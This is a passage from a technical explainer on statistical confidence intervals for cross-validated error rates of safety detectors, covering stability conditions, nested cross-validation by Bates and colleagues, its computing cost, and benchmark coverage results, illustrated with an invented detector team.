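Choosing the k-fold test error as the target removes much of the covariance between losses. Let rᵢ be the loss on item i minus the true error rate of the model that scored it. The difference between the k-fold score and the k-fold test error is the average of the rᵢ. Each rᵢ has variance a₁ − a₂. Within a fold, the rᵢ are uncorrelated because the losses were linked only through the shared model's error rate, which has been subtracted.

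Two items in different folds can still be correlated, since each helped to train the model that scored the other. Suppose the evaluator replaces item j with a fresh item in the training set of the model that scores item i, and rᵢ changes by δᵢ. Making the same replacement the other way round changes rⱼ by δⱼ. Without item j in its training set, rᵢ would be uncorrelated with rⱼ, and likewise with the roles exchanged. It follows that

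Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) = E[δᵢδⱼ]

and this covariance cannot exceed the average squared change. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, uses replacements of this kind throughout and calls the general technique the "free nabla trick".

The average squared change is what Bayle and colleagues call the loss stability of the training method. In full, let h(z; D) be the loss on a new item z of the model trained on D, and let h′(z; D) be that loss minus the model's average loss on new items. If D⁽ⁱ⁾ is D with item i replaced by a fresh draw, then

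γ = average over i of E[(h′(z; D) − h′(z; D⁽ⁱ⁾))²]

A small γ means that no single training item has much influence. If replacing one item raised the loss by the same amount on every new prompt, the k-fold test error would rise by that amount too, and the subtraction would make γ zero.

The variance of the score around the k-fold test error is therefore (a₁ − a₂)/n, give or take at most γ. The usual formula works if γ is small compared with the first term. Bayle and colleagues' condition expresses this as a limit:

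nγ/σ² → 0

Here σ² is the variance across items of the expected loss, where the expectation is over training sets. If the condition holds, and the losses satisfy a mild restriction on extreme values that 0/1 losses normally meet, then

√n (k-fold score − k-fold test error)/σ → N(0, 1)

They also proved that the usual variance estimate, computed by dividing by n instead of n − 1, converges to σ² under only slightly stronger conditions. This does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet, because an estimate can be biased at every sample size even if the bias vanishes in the limit.

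For the invented detector, (a₁ − a₂)/n is 0.000179, almost exactly the usual estimate. The usual interval covers the average error 77% of the time, but if the detector's training method is stable enough, the same interval covers the k-fold test error about 95% of the time. The rest of the variance comes from the k-fold test error, which varies from one set of prompts to another.

Lei describes a chain of steps from the score to its possible targets. The first step, from the score to the k-fold test error, involves sampling noise in the left-out items. The second, to the average error of models trained on n − m items, involves variation in the models' true error rates. The third step is to training sets of all n items, and the fourth is to the fitted model. Bayle and colleagues' theorem covers only the first step. In the invented example, the first step has a standard error of about 1.3 points,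 and the second adds a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

The later steps need further assumptions. The step from n − m to n training items requires that removing an item has little effect on the result, which is a stronger requirement than that replacing an item has little effect. Lei gives the example of a method that returns the average of the data and adds 1 whenever the number of items is odd. Replacing an item barely changes the result, but removing one always shifts it by about 1.

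Austern and Zhou proved a central limit theorem for the average error in 2020, under conditions that also limit how much the effect of replacing one training item depends on another. Lei simplifies their proof and that of Bayle and colleagues, weakens or removes several assumptions, and identifies when the two kinds of theorem are equivalent. An interval for the average error also needs a different variance estimate. Austern and Zhou's estimate uses repeated leave-one-out cross-validation on half-sized data sets, which Bates and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for most training methods.

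Stability can also give finite-sample guarantees, but they are usually too loose to report. Lei proves that, for leave-one-out cross-validation, the mean squared distance between the score and the fitted model's error is at most B²/n + 6Bβ, where B bounds the loss and β is, as before, the average effect of dropping one training item. With 0/1 losses and 500 prompts, the bound on the root-mean-square distance is 4.5 percentage points even for a perfectly stable method, more than three times the usual standard error. Bayle and colleagues computed an interval for ridge regression from another finite-sample inequality, and at its narrowest it was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from their own theorem.

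### Small samples with many features

The stability condition is easiest to judge for 0/1 losses, where γ is at most the share of new prompts on which the verdict switches between right and wrong when one training prompt is replaced. For the invented detector, σ²/n is about 0.00018, or 1 prompt in 5,600. If a replacement switches the verdict on 1 prompt in 100,000, the effect on the interval is negligible. If it switches the verdict on 1 in 5,000, the bound allows the variance around the k-fold test error to double, though it may rise much less.

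Many training methods satisfy the condition by a wide margin when the loss is smooth. For example, Bayle and colleagues cite results under which γ shrinks like 1/n² for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Right-or-wrong scoring is less smooth. If replacing one of n training prompts moves a classifier's decision boundary by an amount proportional to 1/n, the share of new prompts that fall between the old and new boundaries is also proportional to 1/n. Then nγ approaches a constant instead of zero, and the condition fails.

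The failure may be harmless, because rᵢ and rⱼ covary only if each item affects the verdict on the other at the same time, which is much rarer than either effect alone. A second theorem by Bayle and colleagues covers this situation when the number of folds stays fixed. It requires only that the loss on a new item depends less and less on which training set the evaluator drew. For a detector, this holds if versions trained on different sets of prompts come to agree on almost all new prompts.

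With few items and many features, they may not agree. Least squares shows how the ratio of features to items enters. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the prediction error on item i equals its residual from the full fit divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the item's leverage, its pull on its own prediction. The leverages average p/n for p features. If they are all about equal and the noise is normal, the score is proportional to the residual sum of squares, which follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. Its variance works out as

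Var(ē) ≈ (a₁/n) × 1/(1 − p/n)

With 5 features and 50,000 items, the correction is 1.0001, so the usual formula is practically exact. With 20 features and 100 items, it is 1.25, and a nominal 90% interval for the average error would miss about 14% of the time. With 80 features and 100 items, it is 5. Adding items reduces the correction only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of items.

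The simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features is even harder, because the method must also choose which features to use. Each of the ten training sets had 81 observations. By a rough calculation, each of the four real features has a correlation of about 0.3 with the label, but in a sample of that size the strongest of the 996 irrelevant features is likely to show a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 by chance. Replacing a few observations can therefore change which features the classifier uses, and so change its predictions for many new cases. Bates and colleagues suggest that stability may fail in such settings, and say it is unclear how the large-sample theorems relate to samples this small.

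Bayle and colleagues' evidence comes from easier conditions. Their smallest samples had 700 items, and they deliberately used stable settings, such as strong penalties and shallow decision trees. Their intervals had close to 95% coverage there. When they weakened a neural network's penalty and allowed deeper trees, tests comparing two methods gave too many false positives. The intervals for each method alone were still good, because one method's losses vary far more than the difference between two methods' losses, and instability matters only relative to that variation.

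Yousef also found the usual simple formulas, which leave out covariance, hard to improve on. In simulations, they did better than a new variance estimate he had derived from influence functions, which measure how much a statistic responds to a small change in the weight of one observation. This surprised him, and he conjectured that the simple formulas' bias disappears as the data set grows.

None of this shows that the usual interval is wide enough for a probe with thousands of inputs and about 100 labelled items, like the one in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. A strong penalty may make such a probe stable, but an evaluator cannot tell from the score or its usual standard error whether the probe is stable.

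## Computing the interval by nested cross-validation

In nested cross-validation, the evaluator cross-validates on most of the data, compares the resulting score with the score on a held-out fold, and repeats this many times to estimate how far a k-fold score typically lies from the true value. The evaluator does not need to know whether the training method is stable.

"Nested cross-validation" is also the name of an older procedure for tuning a model's settings. The R package nestedcv on R-universe, a software repository, does this tuning, while a different package by Bates and colleagues, also called nestedcv, computes the confidence interval described here.

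### The algorithm

The evaluator shuffles the items into K folds of m = n/K items each and then does the following for every fold:

1. Set the fold aside as the outer fold.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds, leaving out one of them at a time. The average of the resulting n − m losses is the inner estimate.
3. Train one more model on all K − 1 folds together.
4. Score that model on the outer fold. The average of these m losses is the outer mean.
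5. Record the squared gap between the inner estimate and the outer mean. Also record s²/m, where s² is the sample variance of the losses in the outer fold.

After each fold has been the outer fold once, the evaluator reshuffles the items and starts again. Bates and colleagues used 10 folds and 200 repetitions, for a total of 2,000 rounds. The average squared gap estimates quantity (a), and the average of s²/m estimates quantity (b). The variance for the interval comes from the difference between these two estimates.

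In each round, the invented team trains nine detectors on 400 prompts each and tests each on 50 others, then trains a tenth on 450 prompts and tests it on the outer 50. Suppose the nine detectors make 46 errors on their 450 left-out prompts, or 10.2%, and the tenth makes 7 errors on the outer 50, or 14%. The squared gap is then 0.0014 and s²/m is 0.0025. In the next round, the nine detectors might make 51 errors and the tenth 2, which gives a squared gap of 0.0054 and an s²/m of 0.0008. Subtracting s²/m from the squared gap gives a negative number in the first round and a large positive one in the second, so only the average over many rounds is informative.

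### The identity behind the estimate

Write D′ for the items outside the outer fold, Ê for the inner estimate, Err for the true error rate of the model trained on D′, and ē for the outer mean. The evaluator would like to know the mean squared error of the inner estimate, E[(Ê − Err)²], but cannot observe Err. The outer mean is a noisy measurement of it, and Bates and colleagues showed how to remove the noise:

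E[(Ê − Err)²] = E[(Ê − ē)²] − E[(ē − Err)²]

The first term on the right is (a) and the second is (b). To prove the identity, split the gap into two parts:

Ê − ē = (Ê − Err) + (Err − ē)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E[(Ê − ē)²] = E[(Ê − Err)²] + E[(Err − ē)²] + 2E[(Ê − Err)(Err − ē)]

The last term is zero if the outer items are independent of D′. If we hold D′ and its division into inner folds fixed, Ê and Err are constants (for a deterministic training method), and only the items in the outer fold vary. Those items are fresh draws from the same source, so the expected value of their average loss is Err. The cross term therefore averages to zero for every D′, and moving (b) to the other side gives the identity.

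Estimating (b), the sampling variance of the outer mean, again requires independence. If the outer items are independent, this variance is the variance of a single outer loss divided by m, and s²/m estimates it without bias. The estimate is too small if the outer losses are positively correlated.

The proof requires no assumption about how the inner losses depend on one another, because it uses Ê only as a single number computed from D′. It also does not require the training method to be stable or any quantity to be normally distributed.

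Bates and colleagues compare their method with a simpler one, which would compute the usual interval from the inner folds, check how often it contains the outer mean, and widen it until it does so often enough. This would give a prediction interval for the average loss on another small batch of items. That interval is too wide for the true error rate because it also allows for random variation in which items the batch contains. Their method removes this allowance by subtracting (b).

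Suppose the hypothetical team's 2,000 rounds give (a) = 0.00233 and (b) = 0.0018. The typical gap between the inner estimate and the outer mean is √0.00233, or 4.8 percentage points. Most of that is noise from having only 50 prompts in the outer fold, which alone would produce a typical gap of √0.0018, or 4.2 points. The difference between (a) and (b) is 0.00053, and its square root is 2.3 points.

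### From the difference to an interval

The 0.00053 applies to a slightly smaller set of prompts than the team's. Bates and colleagues proved that the difference is, on average, exactly the mean squared error of (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on n(K − 1)/K items, which here means 9-fold cross-validation on 450 prompts. To get a value for all 500 prompts, Bates and colleagues multiply by (K − 1)/K, because sampling variance is normally inversely proportional to the number of items. The team gets 0.9 × 0.00053 = 0.000477. The square root gives a standard error of 2.18 points, compared with 1.34 from the usual method.

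The rescaled estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. If the training method improves abruptly between 450 and 500 prompts, the mean squared error may fall by more than a tenth.

The factor (K − 1)/K is exactly right for a finished model, whose losses do not depend on any training. The inner estimate is then the average of the n − m losses outside the outer fold, so it differs from the outer mean by n/(n − m) times as much as the overall average does. Averaged over all possible outer folds, the square of this difference is s²n/(m(n − m)), where s² is now the sample variance of all n losses. Subtracting the average of the (b) terms, s²/m, leaves s²/(n − m). Multiplying by (K − 1)/K, which equals (n − m)/n, gives s²/n, the square of the usual standard error.

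Bates and colleagues also keep the standard error within two limits. It may not fall below the usual standard error, SE, which would be correct if the n losses were independent. Nor may it exceed √K × SE, which would be correct if the data contained only as much information as n/K independent items, or one fold. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues write the whole rule as a formula:

nested SE = max( SE, min( √max(0, (K − 1)/K × [(a) − (b)]), √K × SE ) )

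In their version, SE is the standard deviation of all the inner losses divided by √n. The team's 200 repetitions produce 900,000 inner losses, but these all come from the same 500 prompts, so the divisor is still √500. The team's limits are 1.34 and 4.24 points, and 2.18 lies between them.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 × 2.18, or about 4.3 points, on each side of the score, compared with 2.6 points using the usual standard error. For a score of 10%, the interval runs from 5.7% to 14.3%, so its upper end is above the organisation's limit of 13%.

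#### Correcting the center

The inner detectors train on only 400 prompts each, while the outer detectors train on 450, so the inner estimates tend to be more pessimistic than an ordinary 10-fold score. The team can estimate this bias without training more detectors, because the ten outer means of one repetition average to an ordinary 10-fold score. Comparing the average inner estimate with the average outer mean shows how much the error rate falls between 400 and 450 prompts.

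To extend this to 500 prompts, Bates and colleagues assume that the error rate follows a curve of the form α + β/n. On such a curve, it falls by β/3,600 between 400 and 450 prompts and by β/4,500 between 450 and 500, which is 0.8 times as much. The total bias is therefore 1.8 times the observed difference, or in general

bias = (1 + (K − 2)/K) × (average inner estimate − average outer mean)

If the team's inner estimates average 10.2% and its outer means average 10.0%, the bias is 0.36 percentage points. Subtracting the bias from 10.2% centers the interval at 9.84%, and the interval then runs from 5.6% to 14.1%.

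In a simulation with 200 observations and 1,000 features, where the true error was 25.6%, ordinary cross-validation averaged 26.7% and the nested estimate 25.6%. The bias correction does not always help. With 90 observations and correlated features, Bates and colleagues report a true error of 25.6%, an ordinary score of 27.5% and a nested estimate of 28.6%. They consider the correction less important than the method's estimate of the mean squared error, which includes the score's squared bias as well as its variance. An interval without the correction therefore still makes some allowance for the bias.

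Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the code published with the method raises the factor of 1.8 to the power 1.5, or about 2.4, but the method's paper has no such exponent. For the invented team, the exponent would lower the center of the interval by a further 0.12 points. When a user asks only for a score, the R package mlr3inferr from mlr-org averages the outer losses instead of using the inner estimates, because the outer losses have a smaller bias.

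#### Losses of 0 and 1

For error rates, Bates and colleagues compute the interval on a transformed scale, on which the sampling variance hardly depends on the error rate itself. If ê is the estimated error rate, the limits on that scale are

arcsin(√ê) ± 1.96 × (nested SE / usual SE) × √(1/(4n))

and squaring the sine of each limit turns it back into an error rate. The middle factor widens the interval by the same ratio as on the original scale. For the invented team that ratio is 1.63. With ê = 10%, the interval runs from 6.1% to 14.7%, slightly higher than the symmetric version at both ends. The transformation matters more when errors are rare, because a symmetric interval can then extend below zero.

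### What the estimate targets

A single model scores the whole outer fold, so the expected value of the outer mean is that model's error rate, and the interval therefore targets the error of the fitted model. To target the average error of the training method in the same way, the evaluator would need an outer measurement whose expected value, given D′, is the average error over many training sets. One trained model cannot supply that measurement.

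The choice of target can affect the interval's width considerably. With the covariances invented earlier, the score had a standard error of 2.19 points around the average error, and the true error rates of detectors trained on different prompts had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the score were independent of the true error rate of the team's detector, it would typically differ from that rate by √(2.19² + 1.7²), or about 2.8 points. The 2.18 points computed above come from separately invented values of (a) and (b), so their closeness to 2.19 is not meaningful.

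An unbiased estimate of the mean squared error does not guarantee 95% coverage, because the interval uses the square root of that estimate, which is noisy, and assumes that the distance between the score and the error rate is roughly normal. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved the interval valid, and that the same is true of most intervals for this purpose.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

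Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem covers only estimates from one ordinary k-fold run, and nested cross-validation also uses the losses of additional models.

The additional models are essential. Suppose that the team tried to save time by running 10-fold cross-validation once, comparing each fold's average with the average of the other nine, and subtracting s²/m as before. In terms of the three numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ that determine the variance of a k-fold score, the rescaled result would on average be

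(a₁ − a₂)/n + (a₂ − a₃)

In the invented example a₂ and a₃ were equal, so the second part is zero and the result is 0.000179, close to the usual estimate but well below the true variance of 0.000479. The shortcut fails because the detectors tested on the other nine folds had all trained on the fold in question. It is therefore not a fresh sample for them, and the cross term in the proof does not vanish. In the nested procedure, the inner detectors are never trained on the outer fold.

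The result is also weaker than the one that Bengio and Grandvalet ruled out. The estimate is unbiased for the score's distance from the fitted model's error rather than for the score's variance, and it applies to cross-validation on 450 prompts rather than 500. Bates and colleagues describe some older schemes that reduce the training data much more. These split the data in half and cross-validate within each half, so every model learns from less than half of the items. Bates and colleagues expect the resulting standard errors to be much too large.

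### Negative differences and repeated splits

The estimated difference between (a) and (b) can be negative because it is a small number obtained by subtracting one noisy average from another, even though (a) and (b) are both true variances or mean squared errors and their true difference cannot be negative.

A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. If the gap between the inner estimate and the outer mean is approximately normal, the squared gap has a standard deviation of √2 times its average, or 0.0033 for the invented team. If the ten gaps in one repetition are treated as independent, averaging their squares reduces this to about 0.00104, which is twice the difference of 0.00053 the team wants to measure. Even if (b) were known exactly, the estimated difference would be negative in about one repetition out of three.

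When the final difference is negative, the lower limit applies and the procedure returns the usual standard error. An evaluator who gets the usual interval from nested cross-validation therefore cannot tell whether the training method is stable or noise has hidden the extra variance.

More repetitions reduce the noise from randomly assigning items to folds. By the same rough calculation, ten repetitions would typically leave the team's standard error between 1.3 and 2.8 points, a range that includes the usual value, while 200 would narrow the range to about 2.0 to 2.3. Bates and colleagues needed around 200 splits to get stable estimates, both in one example they examined closely and in their experiments generally. The default in mlr3inferr is much lower, at 5 folds and 10 repetitions.

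Some noise would remain even with unlimited repetitions, because every split uses the same 500 prompts. Two random sets of 450 drawn from the 500 share about 405 prompts, so detectors trained on them differ much less than detectors trained on separately collected prompts would. If the 500 contain no example of some attack that would confuse the detector, reshuffling can't show the effect of including one. The team's estimate might settle at 2.2 points while a second team with its own 500 prompts settles at 1.7, and neither team could detect the difference by reshuffling.

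### Computing cost

Each round takes K − 1 inner fits and one outer fit, so a repetition with K rounds takes K² fits. With 10 folds and 200 repetitions, the total is 20,000 fits, compared with 10 for ordinary cross-validation.

Almost half of these are duplicates. When fold 1 is the outer fold and the inner cross-validation leaves out fold 2, the detector trains on folds 3 to 10. It trains on the same eight folds when folds 1 and 2 swap roles. If the training method is deterministic, the evaluator can train that detector once and score it on both folds. Ten folds form 45 pairs, so with the 10 outer fits each repetition needs 55 fits, or K(K + 1)/2 in general, and the total falls to 11,000. If training starts from random weights, two fits on the same prompts would differ, and reusing one of them makes the average somewhat noisier.

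Using fewer folds also reduces computation. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count 3,000 fits for 5 folds and 200 repetitions, even after duplicate fits are removed. They also note that the recommendation of 200 repetitions comes with "limited explanation". With 5 folds, however, the invented team's inner detectors would train on only 300 prompts, so the rescaling and the bias correction would have to extrapolate further to reach 500.

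The running time depends mostly on how long a single fit takes. Bates and colleagues needed between 6 and 46 seconds per interval for linear and logistic models on small data sets, where ordinary cross-validation took at most 0.2 seconds. A linear probe is similar, because the evaluator runs the monitored language model once on each prompt, stores the activations, and refits only the probe. If one fit takes 0.05 seconds (an invented figure), 11,000 fits take about nine minutes.

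The computation takes much longer for a detector made by fine-tuning a language model. If each fine-tuning run took ten minutes on one graphics processor, again an invented figure, 11,000 runs would take 76 days and 20,000 would take 139. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total processor time. With 10 repetitions and duplicates removed, the team would need only 550 runs, or just under four days, but the standard error it computed could easily be 1.3 or 2.8 points when the stable value is 2.18.

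*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide that covers nested cross-validation for tuning, recommends parallel execution and warm starts, where each fit begins from an earlier solution. When computing the interval, a warm start is safe only if the earlier solution was fitted without the left-out folds, or if training always reaches the same optimum regardless of where it starts. Otherwise, the detector retains some information about the left-out prompts it is tested on.

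#### A shortcut for some linear models

For ridge regression and similar methods, an evaluator can avoid refitting altogether. The predictions of such a model on its own training items have the form ŷ = Hy, where y holds the labels and the matrix H depends only on the features and the penalty. If I is any set of items, the errors that the model would make on them after training without them are

(1 − H_II)⁻¹ (y_I − ŷ_I)

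Here 1 is the identity matrix, and H_II is the part of H with rows and columns in I. Statisticians have long used this formula to get an ordinary cross-validation score from a single fit. Cao and Stringer use it with I as one fold to get the losses on the outer fold, and again with I as two folds together to get the inner losses from the model that omits both. Computing the whole interval, including the bias correction, therefore requires one fit to all the data and some matrix algebra.

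For a fixed number of folds, the computation needed for the formula and for refitting grows at the same rate as the data set grows. The formula saves computation mainly when there are many folds. By Cao and Stringer's operation count, for 500 items with 20 features, refitting takes fewer operations at 10 folds, and the formula takes fewer at 20.

Cao and Stringer's method covers squared loss, but safety evaluators usually count errors. Because the formula gives the exact left-out predictions, an evaluator with a ridge probe trained on labels of +1 and −1 could still count errors by checking the sign of each prediction. The penalty and any standardisation of the features must then stay fixed across folds, because the formula cannot reproduce a step that the evaluator recomputes for each training set. The formula does not apply to penalised logistic regression, whose predictions are not a linear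 function of the labels, so most probes of that kind still need the 11,000 fits.

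## How far nested cross-validation restores coverage

No theorem guarantees the coverage of nested intervals, so the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers draw many data sets from a source they can sample freely, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals miss the true error. In the original tests, nested intervals with at least 100 observations missed no more often than they should, and were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the usual ones. Results were worse with smaller samples. They were also worse in a later benchmark when the researchers could run only a few repetitions.

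### The original tests

Bates and colleagues computed 90% intervals, which should miss 10% of the time, 5% on each side. They used ten folds and 200 repetitions. The table shows how often the intervals missed the error of the fitted model. The "too low" columns count only misses where the true error was above the interval. These misses matter most for safety because they can let a bad detector pass.

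| Method and data | Observations | Features | Usual: all misses | Nested: all misses | Usual: too low | Nested: too low | Width, nested/usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, harder | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 8% | 5% | 1.23 |
| Logistic regression, easier | 100 | 20 | 14% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 1.47 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 12% | 7% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 1.66 |
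| Sparse logistic, correlated features | 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 1.80 |
| Lasso | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1.27 |
| Lasso | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 14% | 2% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates (real data) | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 20% | 13% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates (real data) | 100 | 99 | 17% | 9% | 13% | 7% | 1.46 |
| Crop types (real data) | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 1.21 |
| Crop types (real data) | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 6% | 5% | 1.52 |

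The usual interval missed more than 10% of the time in every row. The nested interval did so in four rows, all with 90 observations or fewer. In the easier logistic problem, the nested interval was too wide, and its 5% miss rate was slightly further from the 10% target than the usual interval's 14%.

#### Sparse classifiers

The 31% miss rate and the factor of 1.6 given earlier come from the simulation of the sparse logistic problem with 90 observations. The table's 28% appears to come from a separate set of runs, and chance could explain the difference between the two rates. The nested interval missed 13% of the time and was 1.53 times as wide as the usual interval.

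A rough calculation shows why the miss rate did not fall to 10%. If the score is approximately normal, a 28% miss rate means the usual interval extends only 1.08 true standard errors on each side. Making every interval exactly 1.53 times as wide would extend it to 1.65 standard errors and cut the miss rate to 10%. The nested intervals were that wide on average, but their widths varied across data sets, and the narrow ones lost more coverage than the wide ones gained.

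Doubling the data from 100 to 200 observations cut the classifier's error rate from 41.3% to 25.6%. The usual interval still missed the true error rate 21% of the time, compared with 8% for the nested interval. The nested interval also had to be wider relative to the usual one than it was with 100 observations, so the extra data did not fix the usual interval's poor coverage.

The lasso is least squares with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. With the lasso, the usual interval missed more often with more data, 22% of the time with 50 observations and 27% with 100. One possible reason is that 100 observations are enough in some samples, but not in others, to find the four features that matter, which would make the fitted models differ more. The nested interval's miss rate fell from 12% to 5% over the same increase in data.

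#### Least squares with 20 features

Bates and colleagues varied the sample size for ordinary least squares with 20 features. The usual interval had poor coverage until there were about 400 observations, or 20 per feature. With ten per feature, it missed about 15% of the time. The nested interval had good coverage at every size, though it was somewhat too wide in the smallest samples. From 100 observations upward, it was not much wider than the usual interval.

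In another simulation, the number of features grew in proportion to the number of observations. The usual interval's coverage stayed well below 90% no matter how large the data set became, even when the researchers used the known true value to center the intervals correctly. An evaluator therefore cannot judge the usual interval by sample size alone, because 500 prompts may be plenty for a detector with five features but far too few for one with hundreds.

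#### Real data

For the real data, Bates and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 or 100 observations from a larger data set and used the rest to estimate the fitted model's true error. The crime data cover 1,994 US communities, so a draw of 50 left more than 1,900, and the sampling error of that estimate was only about a sixth of the score's.

The crime data with 50 observations gave the worst nested result, a 14% miss rate with intervals 2.82 times the usual width. The procedure caps its standard error at √10 (about 3.2) times the usual one, so many of these intervals were probably close to the cap. In almost all the misses, the true error was above the interval. The loss is a squared difference, so a few unusual communities can contribute much of the average. A sample that contains none of them gives both a low error estimate and a standard error that is far too small, and even tripling that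 standard error may not widen the interval enough to include the true error.

The crop example is closer to a safety detector's task, because it involves separating two classes and the loss is 0 or 1. The usual interval already performed fairly well there, and the nested interval lowered the miss rate from 14% to 8% with 50 observations and from 12% to 9% with 100. It is unclear how much wider the nested interval was at 100 observations, because the paper gives a width ratio of 1.52 in one table and 1.10 in another.

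#### Other targets and other methods

All these figures are for the error of the fitted model. For the average error of the training method, the nested interval's miss rates ranged from 5% to 16%. In the linear model, theory suggests that the interval should be conservative for the average error, but it sometimes missed this more often than it missed the fitted model's error. In the sparse problem with correlated features, for example, it missed the average error 16% of the time and the fitted model's error 13% of the time.

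Bates and colleagues also tried a single split, training on 80% of the data, testing on the other 20%, and then refitting on all of it. The resulting intervals were roughly twice as wide as the usual ones and still missed between 13% and 35% of the time. With 50 observations, the test set contains only ten, which is too few for a normal approximation.

The .632 bootstrap was a stronger alternative. It trains on samples drawn with replacement and blends the error on left-out observations with the error on the training data. In a separate comparison on the sparse problem with 90 observations, its intervals missed the true error 7% of the time and were 1.27 times the usual width, while the nested intervals missed it 14% of the time and were 1.54 times the usual width. On the real data, the bootstrap intervals never missed more than 9% of the time, but they were wider than the nested ones in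 most cases. The bootstrap estimates were also more biased. With 50 communities, the bootstrap estimated the average error at 0.047, when the true value was 0.029.

Austern and Zhou's interval for the average error was about twice as wide as the nested one for least squares with 200 observations and 20 features. Part of that difference comes from a mistaken constant. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that it makes the published standard error too large by a factor of √2, and they confirmed this in a small simulation. The corrected interval would still be about 1.4 times as wide as the nested one.

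### An independent benchmark

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing 95% confidence intervals on 19 data-generating processes. They had no method of their own to promote, whereas a method's inventors usually test it on problems they had in mind when they designed it. They drew 500 data sets for each combination of process, sample size and training method. They estimated true errors on 100,000 further observations, enough to make the noise in those estimates negligible when judging intervals from samples of a few hundred.

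One process was a physics data set with 11 million rows. The other 18 were simulations, four of them based on Bates and colleagues' designs. For seven of the simulations, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on a real table and had it generate millions of new rows. The training methods in the first stage were linear and logistic regression, with and without a ridge penalty, decision trees, and random forests. The benchmark took more than 135 years of processor time.

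#### Samples of 100 and 500

With 100 and 500 observations, nested cross-validation had "remarkably accurate coverage", and its intervals were slightly wider than necessary. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used five folds instead of ten. Coverage was nearly the same whether the target was the error of the fitted model or the average error.

These results are averages over processes and training methods. Intervals that are too wide for some problems and too narrow for others can look accurate on average, so the benchmark does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular detector.

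The usual interval also did better here than in the original tests, with coverage that was generally good but somewhat too low. With decision trees, however, coverage fell as the number of folds increased and was lowest with one observation per fold. This fits the theory that the usual interval needs a stable training method, because changing one training observation can change a tree a great deal. The large failures in the original tests are therefore probably typical of small samples with many features, or of unstable methods, rather than of k-fold scores in general.

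The benchmark also showed that intervals can lose coverage of the true error as samples grow. For methods that keep improving with more data, the interval shrinks faster than the k-fold score's pessimistic bias, so it eventually excludes the true error. Coverage of the k-fold test error stayed stable because that target describes the models trained on the smaller sets. The nested interval's bias correction is meant to prevent the loss of coverage for the true error.

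#### How many repetitions are enough

Average coverage was already good with ten repetitions, but the widths of individual intervals varied a lot below about 25 repetitions. This explains part of the difference from Bates and colleagues, who needed about 200. Coverage averaged over 500 data sets can be good even when each interval depends heavily on how the evaluator shuffled the data. A team that reports a single interval needs that interval to be reproducible, which takes more repetitions.

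For samples of up to about 100, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend either nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 repetitions, or Conservative-Z. Conservative-Z estimates the variance by comparing scores from two separate halves of the data. For larger samples, they recommend either the corrected resampled t-interval, which averages over random splits and enlarges their variance by a fixed correction, or a version of Conservative-Z that needs less computation. The invented team's 500 prompts fall in the second group. Nested intervals also did well with 500 observations, so the recommendation for larger samples reflects the amount of computation as well as accuracy.

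The researchers cut nested cross-validation to three repetitions of five folds to test the three methods on samples of up to 10,000. Coverage stayed consistent for the simpler training methods but became notably worse for two that they tuned automatically, gradient-boosted trees and especially a small neural network. They fitted the network only on samples of 5,000.

The poor coverage is probably due to noise, because three repetitions of five folds give only 15 squared gaps between the inner estimate and the outer mean, far too few for a precise average. For the neural network, almost all the standard errors came from one of the two limits the procedure imposes instead of from the estimated difference. If most of them came from the lower limit, as the poor coverage suggests, then in most cases the 75 model fits produced the same interval as the usual method.

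Randomness in training may have contributed to the nested intervals' poor coverage. Even the best methods did worse when two training runs on the same data could give different models, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues point out that none of the methods formally accounts for this. They did not test whether a few more repetitions would have restored the nested intervals' coverage.

#### Processes on which every method failed

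Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left three of the 19 processes out of their averages because every method did very badly on them. Leaving them out makes all the methods look better than they would over the full set. All three involved predicting a number, and they made up a third of the regression problems.

In the first case, the features had no relationship to the target, and none of the training methods had good coverage. The second case used data on video conversion times, and coverage was poor in small samples but improved in larger ones. In the third, based on the physical properties of proteins, only the linear methods had poor coverage, and ridge regression's coverage got worse as the sample grew. The researchers attribute this to extreme values in the target and strongly correlated features, which make linear models unstable.

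Capping the largest squared errors improved coverage considerably. This is encouraging for safety detectors scored with a loss of 0 or 1, because that loss is already capped. Among the classification losses, log loss had the worst coverage. It has no upper limit and heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so intervals for a detector's log loss are likely to be less reliable than intervals for its error rate.

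### Roth's 55%

Roth's nominal 95% intervals had 55% coverage, much worse than any in the other two studies. A good part of the gap arises because the reference value, an AUC measured on the held-out half of each data set, was about as noisy as the score.

An interval that used exactly the right standard error (SE) would contain the held-out value only 83% of the time if that value were as noisy as the estimate. The difference between the two would have a standard deviation of √2 × SE, so an interval of ±1.96 SE would extend only 1.39 standard deviations on each side. Roth calls the held-out value the ground truth, makes no allowance for its noise, and does not list this noise among the paper's 13 limitations.

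Estimating the standard error from only five fold scores lowers coverage further. With independent, normally distributed fold scores and a noisy held-out value, the interval would contain that value about 76% of the time. Coverage would therefore fall by about 19 of the 40 percentage points between 95% and 55% even if the folds shared no training data.

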